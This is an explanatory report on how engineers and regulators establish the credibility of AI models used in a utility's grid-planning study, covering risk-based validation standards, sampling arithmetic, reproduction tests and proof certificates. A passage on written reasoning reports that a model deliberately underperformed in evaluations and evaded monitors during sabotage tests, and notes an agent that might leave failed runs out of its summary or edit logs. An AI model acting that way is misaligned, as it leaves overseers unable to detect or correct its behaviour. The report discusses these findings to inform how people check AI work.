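A utility could spend years testing a model, so it needs a way to decide how much evidence is enough. ASME's V&V 40 standard, published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices, bases that amount on risk. The team first writes down the context of use, meaning which question the model is used to answer, under which conditions, and how much the decision depends on it. It then rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong answer. More influence or a worse consequence means higher risk, which requires stronger evidence.

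ASME's technical report *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the standard to a model of the tibial tray, a component of an artificial knee. Trays come in several sizes, and the model identifies the worst-case size for fatigue testing. The physical test still shows whether that tray is strong enough, which limits the model's influence. But if the model picks the wrong size, the weakest tray may never be tested. The utility's surrogate plays a similar role if it only selects cases for full simulation.

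IMAG's *ASME VV 40 Model Simulation Standard*, a set of slides from a US government modelling group, says that a team that cannot carry out its plan for gathering evidence may need to redefine the context of use. Redefining it lowers the risk only if people also use the model differently. If a utility described its surrogate as "advisory" but never simulated the cases the surrogate cleared, the surrogate would have as much influence as before.

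*I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, compares V&V 40 with two approaches that divide the work differently. NASA's standard prescribes how thorough each activity must be at each level of risk. A model from Sandia National Laboratories grades the maturity of a simulation but does not link the grade to a decision. The V&V 40 committee left each organisation to determine and communicate its own risk. That makes the standard easy to adapt to power grids, but it also lets a utility that wants its project approved decide how much proof is enough. An early discussion with the commission would be a sensible safeguard.

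### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted ASME's approach for AI. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends seven steps to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The January 2025 document is non-binding, and the US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that month that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The steps are still useful outside medicine because they start with the decision and then turn to the model.

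The first step is to write down the question that the model will help answer. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and everyone in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model, and the question is which participants are at low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring. For the utility's surrogate, the question is which of the 20,000 cases would overload a line or transformer.

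The second step is to define the context of use, including whether other evidence will help answer the question. In the drug trial, the model alone determines which participants go home. In the FDA's other example, an AI system checks images of every vial for the correct volume of medicine, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch before release. The utility could specify that the surrogate predicts loadings for certain grid layouts, up to a stated demand, with at most two pieces of equipment out of service. It would also specify which cases engineers will rerun in full.

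The third step is to rate the risk. The drug-trial model has high influence, and a mistake could kill someone, so its risk is high. For the vials, the consequence of a mistake is also high, but the FDA rates the model's influence as low because of the batch samples, so the overall risk is medium. Companies rate consequence without regard to how they use the model, so an extra check can reduce the model's influence but not the harm from a wrong decision.

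The fourth step is to plan how to establish that the model is credible. The plan describes the model, its data, its training and its testing, in more detail when the risk is higher. Test data must be independent of the data developers used to build the model, and performance figures should come with confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

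Some AI developers use "validation" to mean trying out several versions of a model and keeping the best one, which the FDA calls tuning. A supplier's reported "validation accuracy" may therefore come from data the supplier used to choose the model, so the engineer should ask for results on data that played no part in development. She should also set the pass mark before seeing those results, because she may be tempted to lower it afterwards.

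The company then carries out the plan and, as the sixth step, reports the results and any deviations. A deviation might be a test the team dropped for lack of time, which someone reading only the results would not notice.

In the seventh step, the company decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test the model more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the proposed use. The FDA can also find the evidence insufficient.

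Under the draft, the evidence should be "commensurate" with the risk, but the draft does not specify how many tests a medium risk needs. This leaves the hardest judgment to the company and the agency. The draft also does not cover AI that only helps with tasks such as writing a submission, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

That condition matters because documents can control physical work. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records, which specified how to make and check a drug. Investigators found gaps in the company's process validation, and its representatives allegedly said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them.

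### Who can challenge the model

A plan for gathering evidence achieves little if everyone who reviews it wants the model to pass. US bank regulators addressed this problem in SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on the risks of relying on models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. According to the letter, these people need the right incentives, competence and influence.

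The regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge almost unchanged. The people who provide it must have relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. The guidance also treats the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewers' place on the organisation chart.

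The revised guidance on model risk management sets no enforceable standards. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the revisions as principles-based and more flexible for banks.

Effective challenge emphasises the reviewer's power, which the FDA's steps do not. Suppose the utility asks a senior engineer to review the surrogate a week before the report is due. She may find a serious weakness, but if she can't order another thousand simulations or stop the report, she can only comment on it. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to assess their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. One reviewer at the utility should therefore look at the forecast,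 surrogate and optimiser as a chain.

SR 26-2 applies to conventional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It would cover a model like the utility's surrogate, but not the language model that drafts the report. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework covers permitted uses, human approval of consequential decisions, and records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

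### Twelve overloads among 18,632 cleared cases

The utility's surrogate catches 97% of true overloads and clears 95% of sound cases. Those rates give the following results for the 20,000 cases.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True overloads | 388 | 12 | 400 |
| Sound cases | 980 | 18,620 | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,368 | 18,632 | 20,000 |

Engineers can run all 1,368 flagged cases through the full simulation and dismiss the false alarms. The 12 missed overloads are harder to find because they look like the other cleared cases. They make up about one in 1,550 cleared cases.

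Fully simulating 100 cleared cases chosen at random has only about a 6% chance of finding even one hidden overload. With 12 overloads among the 18,632 cleared cases, the chance that all 100 are sound is (1 − 12/18,632)^100, or about 94%. An engineer could truthfully report that she checked 100 cases and found no errors, but she would probably have reported the same if the surrogate had missed twice as many overloads.

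She can also work backwards to find how many clean checks would be convincing. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate among cleared cases is no higher than 0.064%, she needs enough checks that a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

(1 − 12/18,632)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 4,650.

This standard formula treats each check as an independent draw. If she never picks the same case twice, about 4,100 checks are enough. Either way, she would be simulating more than a fifth of the cleared cases. With 12 overloads in the list, a sample of that size would also have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

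The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the FDA's vial example. Measuring a sample from each batch will reveal a machine that underfills most vials, but it will rarely find the occasional bad vial that the AI system missed. If occasional bad vials are the main concern, the system has more influence than the FDA's "low" rating suggests.

### Rerunning the cases near the limit

The engineer can do much better by using the surrogate's predictions to decide where to look. The surrogate predicts the load on each line and transformer as a percentage of its rating, and flags a case if any prediction exceeds 100%. In a hidden overload, the true load is above 100% but the prediction is not. If the surrogate is usually wrong by only a few percentage points, most hidden overloads will have predictions just below the limit.

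Suppose 900 cleared cases have a highest predicted load between 95% and 100%, and 11 of the 12 hidden overloads are among them. Rerunning those 900 cases in the full simulation would find all 11. The same number of random checks would find fewer than one on average. The 900 reruns and the flagged cases together come to 2,268 full simulations, about 11% of the original 20,000.

The engineer should have a better reason for choosing the 95% threshold than that it is a round number. She can check how far below the limit the surrogate placed the known overloads it missed in testing.

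The method fails when the surrogate is badly wrong. In the twelfth hidden overload, it might predict a load of 70% when the true figure is 115%, perhaps because two simultaneous failures redirect power along a route that never appeared in the training data. The engineer would not find this case by checking predictions near the limit. She has to look instead for unfamiliar cases, such as rare combinations of failed equipment, cases where a separately trained surrogate gives a conflicting prediction, and situations that worry grid operators.

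A modest random sample can still detect a widespread fault. About 300 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the remaining cases are overloads. But 1% of the 17,732 cases left after the near-limit reruns is about 177, so a clean sample would be evidence against a general breakdown but not against rare misses.

Full simulation cannot correct errors in the inputs it shares with the surrogate. If the demand forecast is too low or someone has entered the wrong line rating, both will pass an overloaded case as safe. Full simulation also can't reveal a dangerous condition that nobody included among the 20,000. For some calculations, software can supply a certificate, which is evidence that lets others confirm a result without knowing how it was found. But a certificate based on a wrong demand figure won't reveal that error either.

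At some point the engineer has to stop checking. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on complex models in safety-critical work, describes how too much pessimism keeps out technology that could benefit society, while too much optimism raises the risk of catastrophic failure. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a test used in safety regulation.) For the utility, rerunning 900 suspicious cases is clearly worthwhile. Simulating another 4,000 at random is much harder to justify, and the engineer would probably learn more from a few hundred unusual cases.

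### Conditions outside the training data

Planning studies are particularly likely to take a surrogate beyond its training, because they evaluate changes to the grid. A surrogate trained only on today's network has had no training on the new lines in Plan A or Plan B, so its test results on the existing grid are only indirect evidence about either plan. The developers need to add cases that include the proposed upgrades, train on some of them and test on the rest.

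Checking that each input falls within its usual range can miss the problem. The surrogate's training data may include high demand, a calm evening with no wind power, and the loss of a particular line, but not all three together. With many inputs, any training set will lack most possible combinations, so the engineer has to judge which missing ones could matter.

New conditions are easier to handle with the surrogate than with the demand forecast. If a group of data centres applies to connect, engineers can simulate several hundred cases that include them, test the surrogate on those cases, and retrain it if necessary. Until then, they can send every such case to the full simulation.

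No program can supply the correct figure for demand in 2035. The forecaster can use signed connection agreements and study districts where data centres have already opened, but those districts may differ in electricity prices, cooling needs or backup generators. Nobody knows enough to justify a single figure, even though one would look more useful, so an honest forecast may be a wide range. The engineer can sign for that range if the decision still makes sense across it.

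People can also use a model outside its intended use while its inputs stay familiar. Suppose operators start using the planning surrogate to decide, minute by minute, whether they can safely switch off a line. The grid is the same, but a missed overload could now cause damage before anyone has time to run the full simulation. The Federal Reserve recommends further analysis and a review of existing controls when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. The utility should do the same, starting with a new statement of the context of use.

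### A model updated after validation

Evidence about one version of a model does not automatically apply to the next. Suppose the supplier releases an improved surrogate that catches 98% of overloads, missing only 8 of the 400. It makes fewer small errors than the old version but more large ones. Only 4 of the 8 missed overloads have predictions between 95% and 100%, so the near-limit reruns catch those 4 and leave the other 4 undetected. The old version left only 1 undetected, so the update makes the whole procedure worse even though the surrogate itself catches more overloads.

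Changing versions partway through a study can also distort the choice between Plans A and B, because a difference in their overload counts might come from the software. The simplest remedy is to use one version for the whole study and record which one. If the utility has to update, it should screen both plans again.

For models that remain in use, the FDA draft recommends monitoring performance and repeating some of the credibility steps after a change, depending on the risk and the effect on performance. Such changes include those that some AI systems make to themselves as they adapt to new data, and data drift, in which conditions change while the model stays the same. For example, a surrogate unchanged since 2026 may need retesting in 2029 because the grid around it is different.

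The FDA lets medical device manufacturers get advance approval for specified changes to an algorithm, so that they don't have to make a new submission for each one. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports that the agency issued its final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" in August 2025. According to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*, a plan must describe the changes, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their impact.

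The utility could adopt a similar arrangement, accepting routine retraining on new demand data if the updated surrogate passes a fixed set of difficult cases and a fresh set that the supplier has never seen. The fixed set makes versions easy to compare, and the fresh set helps detect whether the supplier has tuned its model to the fixed cases. A change to the model's structure or to the equipment it covers would require full validation. The engineer would also need to measure the new version's errors near the limit before deciding which cases to rerun.

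This works for software the utility installs itself. A language model that runs on a supplier's computers may change overnight, and the engineer may not find out unless the supplier must announce updates. She can repeat a few standard tasks before each important use and compare the answers with earlier ones, but a short test will detect only large changes. For work she has to seal, she would do better to insist on a fixed version.

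## Explaining a result: understanding the tool or justifying the output

The utility's engineer must be able to explain the report before she seals it. Under licensing rules, she should be able to answer questions about her engineering decisions, but the rules don't specify how much she must know about software when nobody can follow how it reached its output. People who ask for an "explanation" of an AI-supported result also often want different things.

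### Four answers to one question

Suppose a commissioner picks an operating case that the surrogate cleared and asks the engineer to explain why it passed. She could say that the surrogate took the demand, generation and outages in that case, put them through several layers of arithmetic, and predicted that the busiest line would carry 82% of its rating. She could add that low demand was the main reason the prediction was not higher. This is a model explanation, an account of how an AI system arrived at its output.

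She could instead describe the result's provenance, meaning where the inputs came from and how they were processed. The demand figure came from the March forecast and the line ratings from the utility's equipment register. A script replaced two missing transformer ratings with typical values, and a particular version of the surrogate then calculated the result.

Or she could justify the result by giving reasons and evidence for relying on it in this decision. The surrogate caught 97% of known overloads in testing, its errors were usually a few percentage points, and 82% is well below the level at which engineers rerun a case in full. She could justify a result from a surrogate built from hand-written rules in much the same way.

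Finally, she could state the conditions under which the result would be wrong. The line could overload if demand were a quarter higher than forecast, or if the case involved a combination of outages that was not in the training data.

The account of the arithmetic helps the commissioner least. A surrogate computes wrong predictions the same way it computes right ones, so even a perfect description of how it works doesn't show whether the line will stay within its rating. If the engineer runs the case through the full simulation and gets 83%, she can defend clearing it without knowing the surrogate's internal numbers.

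She needs the other three. Test results apply to one version of the software and one range of inputs, so without provenance she can't tell whether her evidence covers the figures in the report. Without a justification she has no reason to rely on those figures, and without limits she can't tell the commission which uses she is vouching for.

A fair objection is that engineers often learn a method's limits by understanding how it works. They know when a beam-bending formula stops applying because they know what its derivation assumed. The same is roughly true of AI. An engineer who knows that the surrogate learned from simulated cases has good reason to distrust it on unfamiliar combinations of outages. She needs that much explanation of the model, but knowing the value of each internal number would not help her further.

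A detailed model explanation matters more when nobody can check the output another way, or when the law entitles someone to the reasons behind a decision.

### The reproduction test

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks for more than an explanation. Its guidelines require an engineer who uses AI to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". A later, milder passage asks engineers to make sure they can understand and replicate AI results and reproduce them "if necessary", but does not specify when that would be.

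There is a good case for the strict wording. Someone who could have done the work without AI knows roughly what answer to expect and which assumptions matter most. She can carry on working if the supplier withdraws the product. A board can also test her ability fairly easily by asking her to work through one case. The requirement fits the guidelines' advice against using AI on projects where the engineer lacks established competence.

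Most engineers could not meet this requirement, though, if it were taken literally. A power-flow program for a large grid may solve thousands of equations together. Nobody would solve them by hand for one case, let alone 20,000, yet engineers sealed such studies long before they had surrogates. A language model's report adds another difficulty, because the same model may word it differently next time.

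The best reply is that the guidelines exclude AI but not computers, so an engineer can reproduce a result with an independent method, including conventional software. She can reproduce the surrogate's result by running the full simulation. She probably couldn't have found the optimiser's Plan B herself, but she can simulate it and confirm its unserved energy. She can also rebuild each table in the report from the simulation files.

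The forecast is harder to reproduce, because two sound methods will rarely give the same number. The engineer could estimate demand in 2035 from the number of customers, their typical use and signed connection agreements. If the learned forecast gives a peak of 1,150 megawatts (MW) and her estimate is 1,090 MW, she can check whether she would choose the same plan at both figures. If they differ by 400 MW, she needs to find out what one of the methods has missed.

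Close agreement between the two methods can mislead her too. If both assume that every proposed data centre will open, both estimates will be too high when developers abandon half the projects. An independent check is useful only to the extent that it doesn't share the AI system's likely errors.

This interpretation makes the rule workable, but the guidelines do not state it explicitly. An engineer who relies on it would be wise to name her independent method at the start of the project, when she can still check whether she has the data and time to use it.

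### Testing the output instead

An engineer could be able to redo a study without ever redoing any of it, so the reproduction test measures the engineer more than the result. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article on AI in architecture, focuses on the result. An architect should be able to test a tool's output, recognise its limits, and "withhold approval when confidence is not justified", but need not perform every task personally or understand every internal operation of the tool. The amount of review depends on how hard the output is to check and what could happen if it is wrong.

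The article's example is a study of fire-safety requirements for a building. A language model cites a provision on the fire resistance of the structural frame, but it has merged the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment, and the provision does not exist in the edition that applies. The architect reads the conclusion and seals the study without looking up the provision. She would have caught the error by working out the requirement from the code herself, which the reproduction test would require her to be able to do. Looking up the citation would also have caught it, in far less time.

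This approach suits work that is hard to produce and easy to check, but it depends on what counts as a test. An engineer who simulated 100 random cases from the surrogate's cleared list could claim to have tested the output, but the earlier screening calculation shows that she would probably find nothing wrong even if the list was unsound. She also has to be willing to withhold approval the day before the report is due.

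The looser test could also pass someone who can run every check on Plan B but cannot plan a grid, and who might therefore miss an obvious upgrade that the optimiser left off its list. The reproduction test would exclude that person, so it works well as a condition for taking on the job, but the looser test is a better guide to whether a particular result is ready to seal. Legal 500 describes its approach as a proposed method and warns that adopting it does not by itself establish compliance with licensing law.

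### The dispute over opaque models

Both tests would allow an engineer to sign for a model whose workings nobody can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, designers should build models that people can follow from the start, rather than build opaque ones and attach explanations afterwards. She argues that attaching explanations is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

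*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, calls a model a black box if its calculations are too complicated for a person to understand or its owner keeps them secret. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary model, so people could not see how the model calculated a figure that might affect whether they went outside. The paper questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for not trying to build an interpretable model.

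This argument is persuasive for the utility's forecast. A simple model could add up household demand, a temperature effect and the expected demand from each new data centre. Anyone reading it would see whether it included the data centres. Being slightly less accurate than an opaque model on past years would matter little, because the main uncertainty is about future customers.

People who argue that a result can be justified without understanding the tool usually cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because patients got better. Surgeons long harmed patients by removing as much breast tissue as possible. A plausible theory predicted that this would prevent cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, careful testing is better evidence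 than a plausible explanation, and rejecting a more accurate model because it is opaque can lead to avoidable deaths.

The argument is strongest where people know little about causes. It applies less well to power flow, because engineers know the physics and can use it to check a surrogate. It applies better to demand, which depends on how households and firms behave, but testing is weaker there because demand in 2035 can't be trialled in advance.

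Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends demonstrated reliability more fully with a philosophical theory he calls computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes Durán's approach as frequentist, or based on how often an algorithm has been right. In his 2025 chapter, he prefers to ask how an algorithm would perform across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up. That is closer to what the engineer needs, because an algorithm's good record on the old grid may be weak evidence of how it will perform on the new one.

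Durán argues that accuracy is not enough to justify an output. He discusses two researchers who trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from others. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to about 48%, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that they had any justification for calling someone a criminal because of their face. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either.

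He therefore looks for three kinds of evidence. The first is technical performance, including validation and a history of successful use. The second is a sound connection to existing science, with suitable experts involved in building the system. The third is scrutiny by a wider community through debate, testing and replication. The surrogate could do well on all three if the utility compared it with the physical simulation, had grid engineers choose the training cases, and let outsiders repeat the tests.

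A tool's reliability can also depend on where it is used. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark closely matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. A utility that buys a forecasting model from a supplier in another region should expect similar problems. Durán acknowledges that he does not say how to weigh the different kinds of evidence against each other, which is the main gap in his account. An engineer therefore cannot use it to decide whether a surrogate with excellent test results but no outside scrutiny is reliable.

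Engineers settled part of this dispute in practice when they accepted computer simulation, since nobody can follow every step of a large simulation either. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that people can gain knowledge from partly opaque simulations if they have good grounds for thinking them reliable. But engineers can read a simulation's equations, which they cannot do with a neural network, so they need to test a learned model more to be equally confident in it.

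*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed the arguments in medicine, where the dispute continues. It found a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. For the utility, a sensible dividing line is whether a result can be checked separately. The engineer can accept an opaque surrogate because she can rerun its doubtful cases. She has a much weaker basis for accepting an opaque forecast for 2035 and should prefer one from a model she can read.

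### Whether feature attributions reflect the model

Feature-attribution methods try to explain an opaque model's prediction by estimating how much each input contributed to it. LIME, a widely used one, fits a simple model that imitates the opaque model near a single prediction. In Durán's example of a system that predicts flu, LIME might highlight sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The explanation describes the simple model, so its accuracy depends on how closely that model matches the opaque one.

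Even exact calculations can give conflicting attributions. Suppose lines 4 and 7 carry power along the same route, one after the other. If either fails, the power moves to line 9. The surrogate predicts these loadings for line 9:

| Lines out of service | Predicted loading of line 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Line 4 | 115% |
| Line 7 | 115% |
| Lines 4 and 7 | 116% |

An engineer wants to know why a surrogate predicts that line 9 will be at 116% when two other lines are out. One method puts each line back in service in turn and measures the change. The prediction falls by one percentage point each time, so neither outage seems to matter. Another method, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages the effect of each outage over the possible orders in which they could occur. The first outage adds 35 points and the second adds 1, whichever line fails first, so each outage is credited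 with an average of 18 points. Both methods analyse the surrogate correctly, but an engineer who saw only the first answer might look for the cause in the wrong place.

Attributions can still expose a model that has learned the wrong thing. One medical model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Seeing how the model used asthma prompted researchers to look for the reason. The pattern was real because hospitals had routinely given these patients intensive care, but it would have been dangerous to use the model to decide who needed that care.

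The utility's engineer could use attributions in the same way, for example to spot a forecast that depends heavily on the day of the week in a district full of data centres. They can help her decide where to test, but they cannot replace the test, because an attribution can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong.

### Whether written reasoning can serve as a record

Language models that work through hard problems usually write intermediate text before they answer, known as a chain of thought, which can look like an engineer's working notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* points out that a model may need to write out the steps to solve some problems, but may explain its answers to simpler ones only because it has learned to. The written steps of a long calculation are therefore more likely to show how the model reached its answer than is a sentence defending a quick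 judgment, such as why a transformer rating looked typical.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people could rely less on its chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's more detailed safety document, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

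These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show how often Astra would misdescribe an ordinary grid study. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

The reasoning of future models may be harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that repeats some of a model's internal processing. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

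If an AI agent ran the utility's simulations overnight, an engineer can ignore its description of what it did and read the simulation program's log instead. That is simpler than judging whether the agent's reasoning is sincere. The log will show a failed run or an altered setting even if the agent's summary omits it. This works only if the agent cannot edit the log, so the utility should block such edits before the study starts.

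### Certificates

A certificate can let others confirm a result without knowing how it was found. For example, suppose a district needs at least 100 MW of extra capacity, and the utility can buy each of these upgrades once.

| Upgrade | Capacity | Cost in millions of dollars | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 50 MW | 30 | 0.60 |
| New line | 40 MW | 28 | 0.70 |
| Battery | 20 MW | 16 | 0.80 |
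| Line sensors | 10 MW | 9 | 0.90 |

An AI system proposes the substation, the new line and the sensors, which together provide exactly 100 MW for 67 million dollars. To see whether a much cheaper plan exists, imagine that the utility could buy part of an upgrade at the same price per MW. It would take all 50 MW from the substation, all 40 MW from the line, and 10 MW from the battery:

30 + 28 + (10 × 0.80) = 66 million dollars.

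No real plan can cost less than this, because real plans have the same options but can include only whole upgrades. The proposed plan therefore costs at most 1 million dollars, or about 1.5%, more than the cheapest possible plan. Anyone can confirm this from the table, and the check is the same whether the plan came from a neural network or a guess.

For the utility's full planning problem, an independent solver uses the same idea on a much larger scale. It looks for the cheapest plan that keeps unserved energy within a reliability limit, which is 500 MWh a year in this example. The solver proves that no plan meeting the limit costs less than 334 million dollars. Plan B meets it and costs 340 million, so its cost is within 1.8% of the cheapest possible:

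(340 − 334) / 334 ≈ 1.8%.

The engineer can now tell another engineer why the optimiser offered no plan at 320 million dollars. No plan at that cost would meet the limit. Without the proof, she could say only that the program had not found one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025), a thesis on automated planning, draws the same distinction. When a planning program fails to produce a plan, it may be unclear whether no plan exists or the program could not find one.

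Sarwar also describes a way to answer "why this and not that?" questions. The software adds the user's alternative to the problem as a requirement, plans again, and compares the results. If someone asks why Plan B includes a new substation, the engineer can forbid the substation and rerun the search. If the best plan found then costs 365 million dollars, she can explain the substation by the money it saves, provided that a new lower bound shows the higher cost isn't just the result of a worse search.

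When a solver reports a bound as proved, that report is still a program's output. To be a proper certificate, it has to include the figures behind the bound, so that a separate and preferably much simpler program can check them.

### What the 334-million-dollar bound leaves unproved

The bound applies to the problem as given to the solver, including the list of possible upgrades, their estimated costs, the reliability limit, the grid model and the demand forecast. If the list left out paying factories to use less power at peak times, a cheaper plan could exist even though the proof was correct for the options the solver had.

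If the demand forecast is too high, a smaller and cheaper plan might have been enough, so the 334-million-dollar bound may not hold for actual demand. If the forecast is too low, the bound will generally still hold, because meeting higher demand usually costs at least as much, but Plan B may no longer meet the limit. Similarly, adding overloads that the surrogate missed can only rule out plans, so the minimum cost cannot fall, but Plan B might be ruled out.

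The 1.8% gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the construction estimates, which could easily be wrong by 10%. For Plan B, that is 34 million dollars, more than five times the gap between its cost and the bound. So although the certificate rules out a poor search, the engineer can't use it to promise that Plan B will turn out to be nearly the cheapest.

The proof also doesn't establish that the limit is worth meeting. Plan A costs 300 million dollars, less than the claimed minimum, and would disprove the bound if it met the limit, but it leaves too much demand unserved, at 900 MWh a year. The proof doesn't settle whether customers should pay another 40 million dollars to avoid 600 MWh of interruptions a year.

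### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can now obtain a certificate for an entire proof by translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model received roughly 4,000 problems.

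Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For these, a mathematician can confirm the formal theorem without following the model's reasoning. The others need human checking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but worried that the proofs without Lean versions might contain serious errors.

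OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. An error in the utility's demand forecast would spread similarly through the screening, the plans and the report.

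Readers can also mistake what a certificate covers. A month before the October release, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two in detail. At one point, the written proof uses a result from earlier literature that the Lean proof does not use.

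Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the Lean check does not show that the argument in the paper is correct.

The utility faces the same risk because a language model drafts its report. The solver may have applied the reliability limit to an average year, while the report states that Plan B meets it in every year. That statement could be false even though the solver's certificate is valid. Someone has to compare the solver's input file with the report's wording, and the engineer who seals the report is the natural person to do it.

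A certificate must also be available to the people who rely on it. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can examine the proof, they can't check OpenAI's claim. A commission that receives the 334-million-dollar figure without the supporting files can't check that figure either.

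People can answer for a result they did not devise. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and said that its model had generated the mathematical arguments. An engineer who seals Plan B does something similar, but she has to answer for the plan's assumptions as well as its logic.

### Questions a signatory should be able to answer

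An engineer who is ready to sign should be able to answer these questions in her own words, from evidence she can produce:

- What decision will this result support, and for which nearby uses would she refuse to sign?
- Where did the important inputs come from, which software versions processed them, and what did a person or an AI agent fill in, change or discard?
- Which engineering choices did the software make, and on what grounds did she accept them?
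- What independent method did she use to check the result, and which errors could that method share with the AI system?
- If the result had been seriously wrong, how likely is it that her checks would have exposed the problem?
- How far could the forecast, the costs or the predicted loadings be off before the decision changed?
- Under what conditions would the result fail, and who would notice in time to act?
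- If there is a certificate, what exact statement does it prove, and does the report make the same claim?
- What finding would have led her to withhold her signature, and did she look for it?

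## How well people catch errors in AI-supported work

The utility's engineer could answer all of those questions well and still overlook a wrong number in the report. Her sign-off protects the public only if competent reviewers usually notice wrong results. Psychologists tested that assumption with automated aids in the 1990s, and researchers have since tested it with risk scores, image classifiers and language models. Their experiments show that the share of errors people catch depends on how hard the output is to check, how much of it there is, and whether the reviewer is better at the task than the tool.

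### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss its errors, because a machine produced it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The utility's engineer would make an error of commission if she paid to relieve an overload that does not exist, and an error of omission if she accepted one of the 12 overloaded cases that the surrogate cleared.

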